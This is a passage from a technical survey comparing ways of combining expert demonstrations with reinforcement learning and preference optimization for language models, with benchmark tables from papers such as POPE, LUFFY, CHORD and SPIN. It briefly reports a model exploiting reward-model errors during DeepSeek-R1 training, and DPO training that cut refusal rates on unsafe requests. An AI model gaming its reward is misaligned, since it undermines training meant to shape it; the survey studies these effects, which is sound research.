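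|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

After training on the first demonstrations, the model was worse than R1-Zero at competition mathematics but much better on the tests judged by comparing answers. The largest later gain on those tests came with the final stage, which included preference rewards. R1-Zero never received such rewards, so the table can't show whether preference optimization could have replaced the demonstrations.

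*DeepSeek-R1* also gives a reason for demonstrations that is unrelated to coverage. The developers used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer led the model to exploit errors in the reward model. When a reward is reliable for only a few hundred steps, the model has to learn more from demonstrations, even if the pretrained model already produces good answers often enough to sample.

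Poor coverage may do less harm when models are trained on comparisons than on automatic checks, but most of the direct tests use offline DPO, which does not sample from the model during training. The developers of Zephyr, a 2023 chat model, found that DPO worked badly without SFT. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) reports that offline DPO alone often fails to beat SFT on larger models and needs an SFT model to start from. ORPO, whose loss includes a term for imitating the preferred response, seemed to depend less on prior SFT.

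The DPO loss is a plausible explanation. It depends on how far training changes the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. A model can therefore reduce the loss while both responses remain very unlikely, and the loss does not require it to write a complete answer of either kind. Sampling more responses before training would not fix this, so pass@k is a less useful guide for offline DPO than for reinforcement learning.

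*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) reports a similar pattern for OPT-350M, a very small model whose untuned answers were often irrelevant or empty. DPO alone did not beat SFT, but it helped when applied after SFT. This comparison is weak evidence because DPO training made one pass through its data and updated only small added matrices, while SFT made two passes.

The SFT stage before DPO may not need to favor good answers. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) argues that this stage is for teaching the model the context and expected format. The method fine-tunes equally on the preferred and rejected responses to avoid revealing which one a person preferred. Similarly, wrong Countdown solutions can be useful demonstrations, though they teach the model a way of searching instead of a format.

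Demonstrations can also severely reduce performance on open-ended tasks. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), a language model graded answers to difficult health questions. SFT on answers without reasoning reduced the score from 0.199 to 0.0004, while reinforcement learning raised it to 0.446. The starting model's reasoning could be switched off, which suggests that its developers had already fine-tuned it for conversation. The result is therefore better evidence against adding a poorly matched demonstration stage to such a model than against using demonstrations at all.

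## Sampling that starts from part of an expert's answer

Fine-tuning on an expert's answer changes the model to make that answer more likely. Expert-seeded sampling leaves the model unchanged and starts some training samples partway through the expert's answer, so the model only has to generate the rest.

Suppose a correct answer takes ten decisions and the model makes each one correctly with probability 0.1, independently of the others. An unaided sample succeeds about once in 10¹⁰ attempts. If the sample starts after the expert's first nine decisions, the model needs only about ten attempts to get the last one right. Once it has learned that decision, training can start one decision earlier, which again takes about ten attempts because the model already knows how to finish. Training works back to the bare prompt after ten stages and roughly a hundred samples. *BREAD* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues,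 2025) gives the general form of this argument. With T steps that each succeed with probability ε, an unaided sample succeeds with probability ε^T, while working backward takes about 1/ε samples per step.

The arithmetic assumes that the model can follow the expert's partial answer, that something can recognize a correct ending, and that one success is enough for the model to learn a step permanently. It also makes a more contested assumption, that what the model learned to do after the expert's nine decisions still works after it has made those decisions itself. If each learned step works 90% of the time, the total rises only from 100 samples to about 170, but the finished model then succeeds unaided just 35% of the time.

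Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2025), in *UFT*, prove a worst-case version. They treat a solution as a path through a tree with B branches at each of H levels. Without hints, any reinforcement-learning method needs to explore at least B^H/4 endpoints on some problem before it succeeds half the time. With ten levels of ten branches, that is 2.5 billion. Their own method, which uses hints, needs on the order of

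B · H⁵ · (log B)² / Δ²

endpoints, where Δ is the difference in reward between a correct and an incorrect answer. With Δ at 0.9, as in their experiments, this comes to about 6.5 million, leaving out a constant factor. Doubling the number of levels multiplies this figure by 32 and the figure without hints by ten billion.

A prefix makes a rare answer easier to sample, but the KL penalty can still keep it rare, as in the earlier worked example. If the ten-decision answer has reward 1, all others have reward 0, and β is 0.1, the ideal optimized policy gives that answer a probability of about 0.0002% when prompted without a prefix. Raising the probability to one half would require lowering β to about 0.043. Many of the experiments with prefixes remove the penalty or make it tiny. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.001 in *UFT*, which would subtract only 0.023 from the reward of a policy that always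 gives this answer.

### Dataset resets for preference learning

Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, developed a version for preference learning, which they call DR-PO. It starts in the usual way, with an SFT model and a reward model fitted to human comparisons. Each round of training then has four steps:

1. Choose a stored answer at random, and a random position within it.
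2. Give the current policy the prompt and the answer up to that position, and let it write the rest.
3. Score the result with the reward model, and subtract a penalty for divergence from the SFT model.
4. After collecting a batch, update the policy with a standard algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO).

Only the choice of starting point differs from ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback.

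In reinforcement learning, a reset means returning to an intermediate situation and continuing from there. Giving a language model a partial answer resets it exactly, because its situation consists only of the prompt and the text so far. A robot usually can't return to the exact situation it was in halfway through a task. Where resets are impossible, Chang and colleagues suggest letting the SFT model act up to the chosen point before the policy in training takes over.

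DR-PO can provably come within any chosen ε of the true reward of any policy that the offline data covers, even if that policy isn't the best possible one. The number of labeled pairs it needs grows with the SFT model's coverage coefficient for that policy, and with the largest such coefficient for any policy within a certain KL divergence of the SFT model. The number of new samples it needs per round grows with the corresponding ratio for partial answers. The proof assumes that the candidate reward functions include the true one, and that the learner can represent the value of each partial answer. Unlike some earlier offline methods, DR-PO doesn't need to search for the policy that does best under the worst plausible reward function.

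This theorem does not give the saving in the ten-decision example, because its stored answers come from the SFT model itself. A model that almost never makes the right decisions will produce almost no useful prefixes. Using the ratio for partial answers doesn't help either, because the last partial answer is the whole response, so both ratios are ten billion in the example. The saving requires prefixes from someone who succeeds far more often than the model.

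In their main experiment, Chang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on the Reddit summarization task and took the prefixes from the human-written summaries. GPT-4 then compared each method's summaries with the human ones.

| Method | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 31.6% | – |
| DPO | 52.6% | 37.3 |
| PPO | 62.3% | 16.3 |
| DR-PO | 70.2% | 16.8 |

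The policy wrote its test summaries from the prompt alone, even though nearly all its training samples had started partway through a human summary. Its summaries shared about as many words with the human ones as PPO's did, so it had not simply learned to copy. When Chang and colleagues varied the share of samples that began with a reset, the win rate was 60.7% with none, 66.5% with half and 68.5% with all. These figures come from one training run per setting and 600 test summaries, so differences of two or three points mean little.

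DR-PO also did better on news articles, which the policy had never trained on. It won 12.0% of comparisons with human summaries, against 8.5% for PPO and 10.5% for a model fine-tuned on news summaries. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, GPT-4 preferred DR-PO's responses to those of the other methods for models of 125 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small and weak even by the standards of 2024. Resets improved ordinary preference optimization, but the experiment didn't test whether they can make up for missing coverage, which is their most attractive use, because every policy had already trained on the human summaries during SFT and could write an acceptable summary unaided. The experiments that do test whether resets can make up for missing coverage use verifiable rewards, mostly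 on mathematics. Of the methods in this section, only DR-PO learned from human comparisons.

### Prefixes for problems that the model cannot solve

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (*POPE*, 2026) collected 256 mathematical problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed in all 128 attempts. They first tried remedies that need no expert. Rewarding greater randomness in the output, loosening the limits on each update and optimizing pass@k directly did not make more problems solvable. Adding easy problems sped up early progress on the hard ones, but performance on them then stalled below the level reached by training on the hard problems alone. They attribute this to ray interference, in which reinforcement learning keeps improving the model on problems where it already earns reward instead of on the others.

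Privileged on-policy exploration (POPE) uses a human-written solution to each hard problem. The method cuts the solution at evenly spaced points and keeps the shortest prefix from which the starting model succeeds at least once. If no prefix works, it uses a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. A guided prompt contains the problem, the prefix, and an instruction to study the partial solution and continue from where it stops. Half the hard prompts are guided, and the other half contain only the problem. Training adjusts the probability of the text that the model writes, but not of the human prefix.

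The table gives success rates without any guidance. HMMT, like AIME, is a mathematics competition.

| Training problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard, with POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
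| Hard and 1,000 easy, with POPE | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the hard problems produced most of the gain in pass@1, even though the model had previously failed each problem 128 times. A long run draws far more samples than a preliminary test, as with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The prefixes did more for pass@16, and they helped pass@1 most when training also included 1,000 easy problems. But the model trained on the hard problems, so its scores on them may partly reflect answers it had learned. On the two competitions, which the model had not trained on, POPE added 0.1 to 6.8 percentage points.

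The guided prompts never appear at test time, so the improvement has to transfer to unguided prompts. Qu and colleagues explain the transfer as follows. Guided samples teach the model to finish a solution from a promising intermediate point. Models that reason at length often restate, check and redo earlier steps, so these samples also pass through points closer to the start of the problem. The model has some chance of reaching those points without guidance. When it does, it has already learned to finish from there, and the resulting reward reinforces the steps that led there.

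To test this, they changed the instruction to forbid the model from repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning the partial solution. The model then solved more of the guided problems but had a lower pass@32 on the unguided ones, as the explanation predicts. The explanation also suggests that transfer would be weaker in a model that follows instructions poorly or writes short answers without revisiting its steps.

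The prefix can also come from a model. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a method called PrefixRL. They sampled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model until it solved each hard problem once, then used the openings of those solutions as prefixes. Compared with SFT on the same solutions followed by reinforcement learning, PrefixRL reached the same training reward with half the computation, including the computation used to find the solutions, and scored 12 percentage points higher on AIME 2025. The model often learned strategies that differed from the one in the prefix, and prefixes from a Qwen model also worked.

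Their theory also comes closer to the saving in the ten-decision example. Leaving out constants, their bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one is

√(KL / T) + √(log(T·|F|/δ) / N).

T is the number of updates, N is the number of samples per update, |F| is the number of candidate value functions, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. KL is the divergence from the source of the stored solutions to the starting model. In the ten-decision example, KL is 23, the natural logarithm of ten billion, so about 2,300 updates bring the first term down to 0.1. The bound does not count the attempts needed to obtain the stored solutions. A model that had to find its own solutions would still need about ten billion attempts.

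### Changing the length of the hint

Unlike POPE, which keeps the same prefix for each problem throughout training, BREAD adjusts the prefix to the model's current ability. The model first tries a question eight times without help. If every attempt fails, the algorithm divides an expert's solution into ten parts and supplies the first half as a prefix. It lengthens the prefix if all eight new attempts fail, shortens it if all succeed, and trains on the attempts once they include both successes and failures. The model needs a prefix less often as it improves.

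On NuminaMath-CoT, a large set of mathematical problems, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 64.7% accuracy with BREAD, 53.7% with SFT on all the expert solutions followed by GRPO, and 47.5% with GRPO alone. On the easier MATH problems, BREAD scored 84.3% and SFT followed by GRPO scored 84.6%, although BREAD used expert solutions for only 19% of the training questions.

Zhang and colleagues also trained on 400 questions from a set that an SFT model had failed three times each, and tested on another 100 from the same set. Only BREAD produced a clear improvement. The questions were selected much less strictly than POPE's, which required 128 failures. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a small model may be unable to finish a solution even when given most of it, because it can't follow the expert's reasoning.

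*UFT* shortens the hints on a fixed schedule. At the start of training, the prompt includes on average about 95% of the available hint. This share falls smoothly over the first 300 of 500 steps, after which hints stop. Liu and colleagues designed the schedule in response to R³, an earlier method that draws hint lengths uniformly throughout training. They argue that R³ leaves the model poorly prepared for tests without hints. In their comparison, the schedule did better than R³, but for small models it did worse than SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

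They therefore added a term that trains the model to reproduce the hint, which POPE is designed to avoid. The results, averaged over several benchmarks, depended heavily on model size.

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 3.3% | 32.2% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 7.3% | 17.3% |
| UFT | 9.5% | 30.9% |

The smallest model benefited from imitating the expert's text, while the larger one did better without prior SFT. A hint can give a model a starting point from which it might succeed, but the model then learns from each sample only whether the final answer was right. If it lacks the knowledge to write the expert's steps, it learns much more from training on the expert's text. POPE's 4-billion-parameter model could already reason at length and follow instructions, so it needed this training less.

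### Guidance at single tokens and from weaker models

A prefix fixes every word of the opening, including many that make no difference to the solution. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, guide the model only where it is uncertain. At each token, their method, MENTOR, samples from a mixture of the policy's distribution and that of a stronger model. The stronger model's weight is

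w = min(1, H/γ),

where H is the entropy of the policy's distribution, a measure of its uncertainty, and γ is a threshold set from the entropies in the batch. When the entropy is half the threshold, the two models have equal weight. When the policy is nearly certain, it chooses almost alone. A guided answer affects training only if it scores above the average of the unguided ones, and its influence declines as training proceeds. MENTOR needs an expert model that uses the same tokens and can run during training, so a collection of written solutions is not enough. Jiang and colleagues report gains on six mathematical benchmarks.

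Prefixes can also help when no expert is involved. Shen, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with prefixes from two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-3.2-1B, in *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (August 2026). Each training prompt had a 20% chance of including a prefix. A language model graded 200 prefixes from each source and judged most of the small models' prefixes uninformative or misleading. Yet Gemma's prefixes raised average pass@1 on six benchmarks from 38.3% under ordinary GRPO to 39.0%, and pass@128 from 67.8% to 70.7%.

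Shen and colleagues conclude that the prefixes help by moving the model away from its usual openings, which slows its loss of variety. Prefixes from two Qwen models contained better mathematics but helped less, perhaps because they resembled what the model would have written anyway. The evidence is only suggestive, because the gains are small and do not vary smoothly with the share of prompts that include a prefix. The untrained model still had the highest pass@128, at 72.2%, so the weak prefixes preserved coverage that GRPO would otherwise have lost but added none.

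This differs from POPE's task, where the model had to find solutions it almost never produced. But it suggests that in any experiment with expert prefixes, some of the benefit may come from the unfamiliar opening rather than the expert's knowledge. Comparing expert prefixes with equally long ones from a weak model would separate these two effects.

### Learning to continue from places the model cannot reach

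The main objection to prefix methods is that the model may learn to continue an expert's partial answer without learning to get that far alone. In the ten-decision example, suppose every training sample begins after the expert's fifth decision and the model learns the last five perfectly. Its unaided success rate rises from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵, but only about one in 1,600 batches of 64 samples would contain a success, so unguided training would still rarely have one to learn from. If the prefix covered only two decisions and the model learned the other eight perfectly, the unaided rate would reach 1%, and 47% of batches would contain a success. This is a reason to use the shortest prefix that works, as POPE does, or to keep moving the starting point toward the beginning of the answer.

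Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) state the objection formally in *Off-Context GRPO*. Guided training maximizes the success rate when the prompt contains both the problem and the hint, but users care about the average success rate when the prompt contains only the problem. The best policy for one objective can be useless for the other. Excluding the hint's tokens from the loss doesn't fix this, because the model still conditions on them when it writes the rest. In experiments with models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, guided methods without a correction did worse than ordinary GRPO.

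Setlur and colleagues prove that any policy that is best on a mixture of prefixed and original problems is also best on the original problems, provided that the stored solutions are correct and some policy in the class can reproduce them all exactly. This result applies only if training finds a best policy for the mixture. A real run could stop before then, having learned to finish the prefixed problems and little else.

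Agrawal and colleagues instead correct each update. They sample an answer y with the hint, then weight it by

π(y | problem) / π_old(y | problem and hint),

where π_old is the policy that wrote the sample. An answer that merely copies a detailed hint is very unlikely without it and receives almost no credit. An answer that the model could have written anyway keeps most of its credit. If the model succeeds with probability p alone and q with the hint, the average weight at the start of an update is p/q for successes and (1 − p)/(1 − q) for failures. With p at 0.001 and q at 0.5, these are 0.002 and about 2.

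The correction restores the right objective but also much of the original difficulty. Without a hint, one sample in a thousand succeeds and counts fully. With the hint, half the samples succeed, but each success counts for 0.002 on average, so the total credit for successes is the same. Guidance replaces rare large updates with frequent small ones, which makes training steadier but does not make the average update larger. This holds for the idealized version in the paper's analysis, whereas the version used in training applies the weights to each token separately and limits their size. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the trained version improved on GRPO by a relative 13.8%, and it also beat GRPO on the smaller models.

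Another remedy is to keep the hint out of the model's context altogether. In October 2026, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When All Rollouts Fail*, introduced PICO, in which a teacher model sees the expert's solution and the student sees only the problem. The two models choose each token together:

1. Each model lists the tokens it considers most likely.
2. The algorithm keeps the tokens on both lists, lengthening the teacher's list until the kept tokens hold at least a set share of the student's probability.
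3. It samples from the kept tokens in proportion to the student's own probabilities. If no permitted list is long enough, the student chooses alone.

PICO does this only when all eight of the student's own attempts have failed. If the joint answer passes the automatic check, it replaces one of the failed attempts. The student might have taken every step of that answer from the original prompt. If the kept tokens hold a share Z of the student's probability, the KL divergence at that step is −log Z, so the minimum share also caps the divergence.

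That cap limits which problems the method can help solve. Suppose the minimum share is 0.5 and each of the ten decisions is a single token. The teacher can then at most double the chance of the right choice, from 0.1 to 0.2, so joint decoding succeeds about once in ten million attempts. An expert's prefix could get the student past as many of these decisions as needed. Joint decoding recovered a correct answer for up to 80% of the groups in which every attempt had failed, so most of those failures were much less extreme than this example.

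PICO raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on six benchmarks to 32.0%, compared with 27.9% for GRPO and 25.5% for Prefix-RFT, which starts some samples from expert prefixes. On the four mathematical benchmarks, PICO averaged 37.2%, compared with 33.8% when the teacher alone wrote the replacement answers and 32.7% for GRPO. Most of the gain over GRPO on these four benchmarks therefore came from keeping the replacement answers close to the student.

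The teacher in these tests was an instruction-tuned model, so some of the benefit may have come from its greater ability rather than from the expert solutions. In tests on interactive tasks, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by starting the student and teacher as the same model and showing the solution only to the teacher. PICO averaged 74.3% on these tasks, compared with 67.5% for GRPO and 69.1% for Prefix-RFT. PICO is harder to apply to human preferences because it uses an automatic check, and a high learned reward is weaker evidence than a passed check that a rare answer is good.

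## Using whole demonstrations before or during optimization

A developer who has complete expert answers can use them whole, without cutting them into prefixes. Developers usually train the model to imitate these answers first, then begin reinforcement learning. Since 2025, several "mixed-policy" methods have instead put the expert answers into the reinforcement-learning stage, alongside the model's own samples.

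### The case for each order

The main argument for imitating first is that reinforcement learning then has successes to reinforce from its first step. Imitation also takes less compute. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, estimate that training on a demonstration takes 6 arithmetic operations per model parameter per token. Generating a response and then training on it takes 8, and they generate eight responses per prompt in reinforcement learning. For answers of equal length, each prompt therefore takes about 11 times as much compute in reinforcement learning as in SFT, and the model learns little from the prompt if every response fails.

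Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, argue against a separate SFT stage before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and tested it on competition mathematics throughout training. Accuracy fell at first, rose above its starting level, then slipped again. DeepSeek-R1's solutions averaged 6,132 tokens and the model's own averaged 659, so the model lost a style that worked before it had learned another. Reinforcement learning starts from a disrupted model if it begins too early and from an overfitted one if it begins too late. The best time to switch also depended on the task, with a longer SFT stage giving better final results in mathematics and a single pass working better for tool use.

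Mixing the two might avoid this problem by having the model imitate the expert only where its own attempts fail.

### LUFFY: an expert's answer among the model's own

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, which modifies GRPO. For each question, the model writes seven solutions, and LUFFY adds a correct one written by DeepSeek-R1. Each solution's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, is its reward minus the average reward of the eight.

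If all seven of the model's solutions fail, the average reward is 1/8, so the expert's solution has an advantage of 7/8. If six of the seven succeed, the expert's advantage is 1/8, and if all seven succeed, it is zero. The model therefore imitates the expert less as it improves, without a schedule for reducing the imitation.

The expert's solution did not come from the model, so the update needs a correction. Importance sampling, the standard one, weights each token by

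π(token) / π_expert(token).

Yan and colleagues set the denominator of the weight to 1, so they can use existing datasets without recalculating DeepSeek-R1's probabilities or reconciling the two models' different ways of dividing text into tokens. The weight is then the model's own probability for the expert's token, so tokens the model finds unlikely count least, even though they would improve coverage most. In their tests, this version learned quickly but then stalled at about the level of ordinary reinforcement learning, and its samples soon lost their variety.

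They therefore replaced the weight p with f(p) = p/(p + 0.1). Differentiating f shows that each expert token's log-likelihood gradient now has the weight

0.1·p / (p + 0.1)².

This is largest when p is 0.1, so training concentrates on tokens that the model considers possible but unlikely.

### CHORD: imitation as part of the loss

Zhang, Xie and colleagues keep the expert's answers out of the group of samples. Their method, CHORD, minimizes

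(1 − μ) · (GRPO loss) + μ · (SFT loss).

The usual sequence is the special case in which μ starts at 1 and then drops to 0. One version of CHORD lowers μ gradually, from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps. Another holds μ at 0.1 and multiplies each expert token's term in the SFT loss by p(1 − p), where p is again the model's probability for that token. Without these token weights, none of the fixed values of μ tested gave a significant improvement over reinforcement learning alone.

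The table compares the weight each method gives to an expert token's log-likelihood gradient, before multiplying by the advantage or μ.

| Model's probability for the expert's token | SFT | LUFFY without shaping | LUFFY | CHORD with token weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
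| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

LUFFY and CHORD both give almost no weight to tokens that the model would almost never produce. This protects a style that already works, but a model that lacks the expert's method needs to learn those tokens. Given these weights, mixing in demonstrations should probably work best for models that already come close to covering the expert's answers.

In both papers, mixing demonstrations into reinforcement learning outperformed the usual sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LUFFY averaged 50.1% on six mathematical benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for the usual sequence and 45.5% for reinforcement learning alone. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, LUFFY scored 57.8%, compared with 44.8% for the usual sequence.

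CHORD with token weights scored 62.5% on AMC, a mathematics competition, and 18.2% on AIME 2024. The best version of the usual sequence scored 58.4% and 17.1%, although Zhang, Xie and colleagues chose its SFT checkpoint by its test results, which favors the baseline. CHORD also beat reinforcement learning alone on medical questions whose answers a program can't check with certainty, the closest setting in either paper to learning from preferences.

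### Two bugs and a corrected comparison

Limozin and colleagues found that software bugs had weakened the SFT baselines in LUFFY and several later papers. Training software often splits a batch into micro-batches that fit in memory and adds up their gradients before each update. From September 2024, an option in the widely used DeepSpeed library that moves the optimizer to the CPU silently dropped every micro-batch's gradient except the first. Yan and colleagues ran SFT with OpenRLHF, which relied on DeepSpeed.

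OpenRLHF had a second bug. It averaged the loss within each mini-batch and then averaged the results. If one mini-batch contains 100 response tokens and another 900, each token in the first counts nine times as much as each token in the second.

Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and together, then measured the average SFT score on six benchmarks. It was 48.3% with both bugs, 49.1% after they fixed the averaging, 53.4% after they fixed the optimizer, and 54.0% after they fixed both. An independent implementation scored 53.8%. The optimizer bug lowered the SFT score but didn't affect the mixed methods, which ran in different software, so it biased the comparisons in their favor. The baseline for SRFT, another mixed method, was weak instead because SRFT's developers had used a learning rate one-tenth as high. Their SFT settings lowered the score by 5.5 points when Limozin and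 colleagues reproduced them.

The corrected comparison covers five mixed methods that share a training set of about 46,000 problems. Besides LUFFY and Prefix-RFT, they are:

- ReLIFT, which interrupts reinforcement learning for SFT on problems that the model fails;
- SRFT, which combines both losses in every batch;
- HPT, which uses SFT on a question when all the model's attempts fail and GRPO otherwise.

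| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, other subjects | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| Corrected SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 55.6 | 59.2 | – |
| Corrected SFT, then 500 steps of RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY (rerun) | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT (rerun) | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| Prefix-RFT (published) | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
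| HPT (published) | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| SRFT (published) | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |

The usual sequence beat the best mixed method on mathematics by 3.8 points with Qwen and 22.2 points with Llama. LUFFY scored lower in the rerun than its published 50.1%, but corrected SFT without reinforcement learning beat even the published score.

Llama had seen much less mathematics in pretraining, and its training rewards show why the order mattered so much. Reinforcement learning after SFT began with a reward of about 60%, while LUFFY and ReLIFT began near zero and never exceeded 30% in 500 steps. When all of Llama's own attempts fail, LUFFY can still learn from the expert's solution, but it heavily discounts the tokens to which Llama assigns low probability.

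Yan and colleagues had presented Llama as a case where mixing demonstrations into reinforcement learning succeeds, because its reward on hard problems collapsed to zero under reinforcement learning alone but rose steadily with LUFFY. The two findings are compatible, since using demonstrations during optimization can be much better than not using them and still much worse than using them first.

By the estimate Limozin and colleagues use, SFT followed by 50 steps took 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, compared with 6.7 × 10¹⁹ for LUFFY and 8.8 × 10¹⁹ for ReLIFT. The same arithmetic puts the 500-step run at about 14 × 10¹⁹, twice as many as LUFFY, so its score of 57.0% is not a comparison at equal computation. The 50-step run answers that objection, because it used less computation than either rerun method and its 55.6% still beat every mixed method on mathematics. Limozin and colleagues raised the learning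 rate fivefold for that run.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. SFT made three passes through the demonstrations, while LUFFY used 64,000 expert solutions over 500 steps, or about 1.4 passes, and reduced the weight of most tokens. Part of LUFFY's deficit may therefore come from learning less from each demonstration.

### What the corrected comparison leaves open

Limozin and colleagues trained two models, only on mathematics with verifiable rewards. They reran two of the five mixed methods once each and took the other scores from the original papers, which had used a simpler prompt for Llama. They could not confirm the exact SFT settings behind the ReLIFT and HPT baselines. SRFT still scored higher than the usual sequence outside mathematics, at 62.5% to 59.9%.

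They did not test CHORD, though they list it among the methods whose SFT baselines may need checking. CHORD's setting also differs in ways that favor mixing. Zhang, Xie and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models and used only 5,000 mathematics demonstrations. They acknowledge that methods closer to SFT may be better when the model is weak and good demonstrations are plentiful, which was the case in the Llama experiment.

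The developers of the mixed methods do not seem to have published a reply. Work on such methods has continued, and *MOER* (October 2026) still describes them as moving beyond SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

A developer could also use both, by running a proper SFT stage and then mixing expert answers into reinforcement learning. Limozin and colleagues note that none of the mixed-method papers they examined reports this combination. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) uses it to teach a model new facts, because the model's own samples often don't include a fact it has just been taught.

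*LAPO* (2026) uses the SFT model in another way, by averaging its scores for each possible next token with those of the policy being trained and sampling from the result throughout reinforcement learning. Accuracy on MATH was 7% to 15% higher than when GRPO only started from the SFT model, which suggests that ordinary training had lost some of what the demonstrations taught. However, LAPO's reported accuracy is for the two models combined, so the gain may depend on running both after training.

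### An expert's answer as one side of a comparison

In preference optimization, a developer can use a whole demonstration by pairing it with one of the model's own answers and labeling the expert's as preferred, so nobody has to judge the pair. SPIN, introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), does this in rounds, using the previous round's model to write the rejected answers and as the reference. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that SPIN's loss closely resembles DPO's. But because the expert's answer is always preferred, SPIN is a form of imitation. Training converges only when the model's distribution matches the demonstrators', so their quality limits how good the model can become.

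For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the DPO loss is

−log σ( β·log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β·log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The loss depends only on the gap between the two terms. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that the reference gives the expert's answer a probability of 0.000001 and the model's own answer 0.01.

| | Expert's answer | Model's own answer | DPO loss |
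|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| The expert's answer becomes likely | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Both answers become rarer | 0.0000001 | 0.00000001 | 0.27 |

The last two outcomes have the same loss, but in one the expert's answer is 100,000 times as likely as before, and in the other it is one-tenth as likely. In the second case, almost all the probability has moved to answers outside the pair.

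The margin can also widen while the expert's answer remains the less likely of the two. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with SPIN and found this in nearly half of the samples they examined. Their alternative, T-SPIN, removes the reference model from the loss and adds comparisons with answers from the initial model. This made the expert's answers more likely than the model's own. With 50,000 demonstrations, T-SPIN averaged 43.5% on ten benchmarks, compared with at most 41.1% for SPIN and 42.0% for SFT on 200,000 demonstrations. But T-SPIN's loss also depends only on differences in log-probability, so it doesn't prevent both answers from becoming less likely.

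Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied that kind of fall, which they call likelihood displacement. Its cause is visible in a single small update. If g_w and g_l are the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, the update changes log π(y_w) in proportion to

‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l.

This is negative when the model represents the preferred and rejected answers so similarly that training against the rejected one lowers the preferred one's probability by more than training on the preferred one raises it.

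They first tested this with one-word answers to a single prompt, after SFT on the preferred words. At its lowest point, the preferred word's probability had fallen by between 0.21 and 0.96. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply.

In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. The training instead lowered the share of unsafe requests that the model refused from 74.4% to 33.4%, and for Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that both preferred and rejected answers can also become less likely on test data, so the effect is not confined to the training pairs.

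Razin and colleagues prevented the drop in refusals by adding an SFT term for the preferred answer, because this term directly penalizes lowering that answer's probability. Keeping only the 5% of pairs whose answers were least similar in the model's internal representations raised refusal rates further. They also found no displacement when they used a separate set of human-labeled answers from many models.

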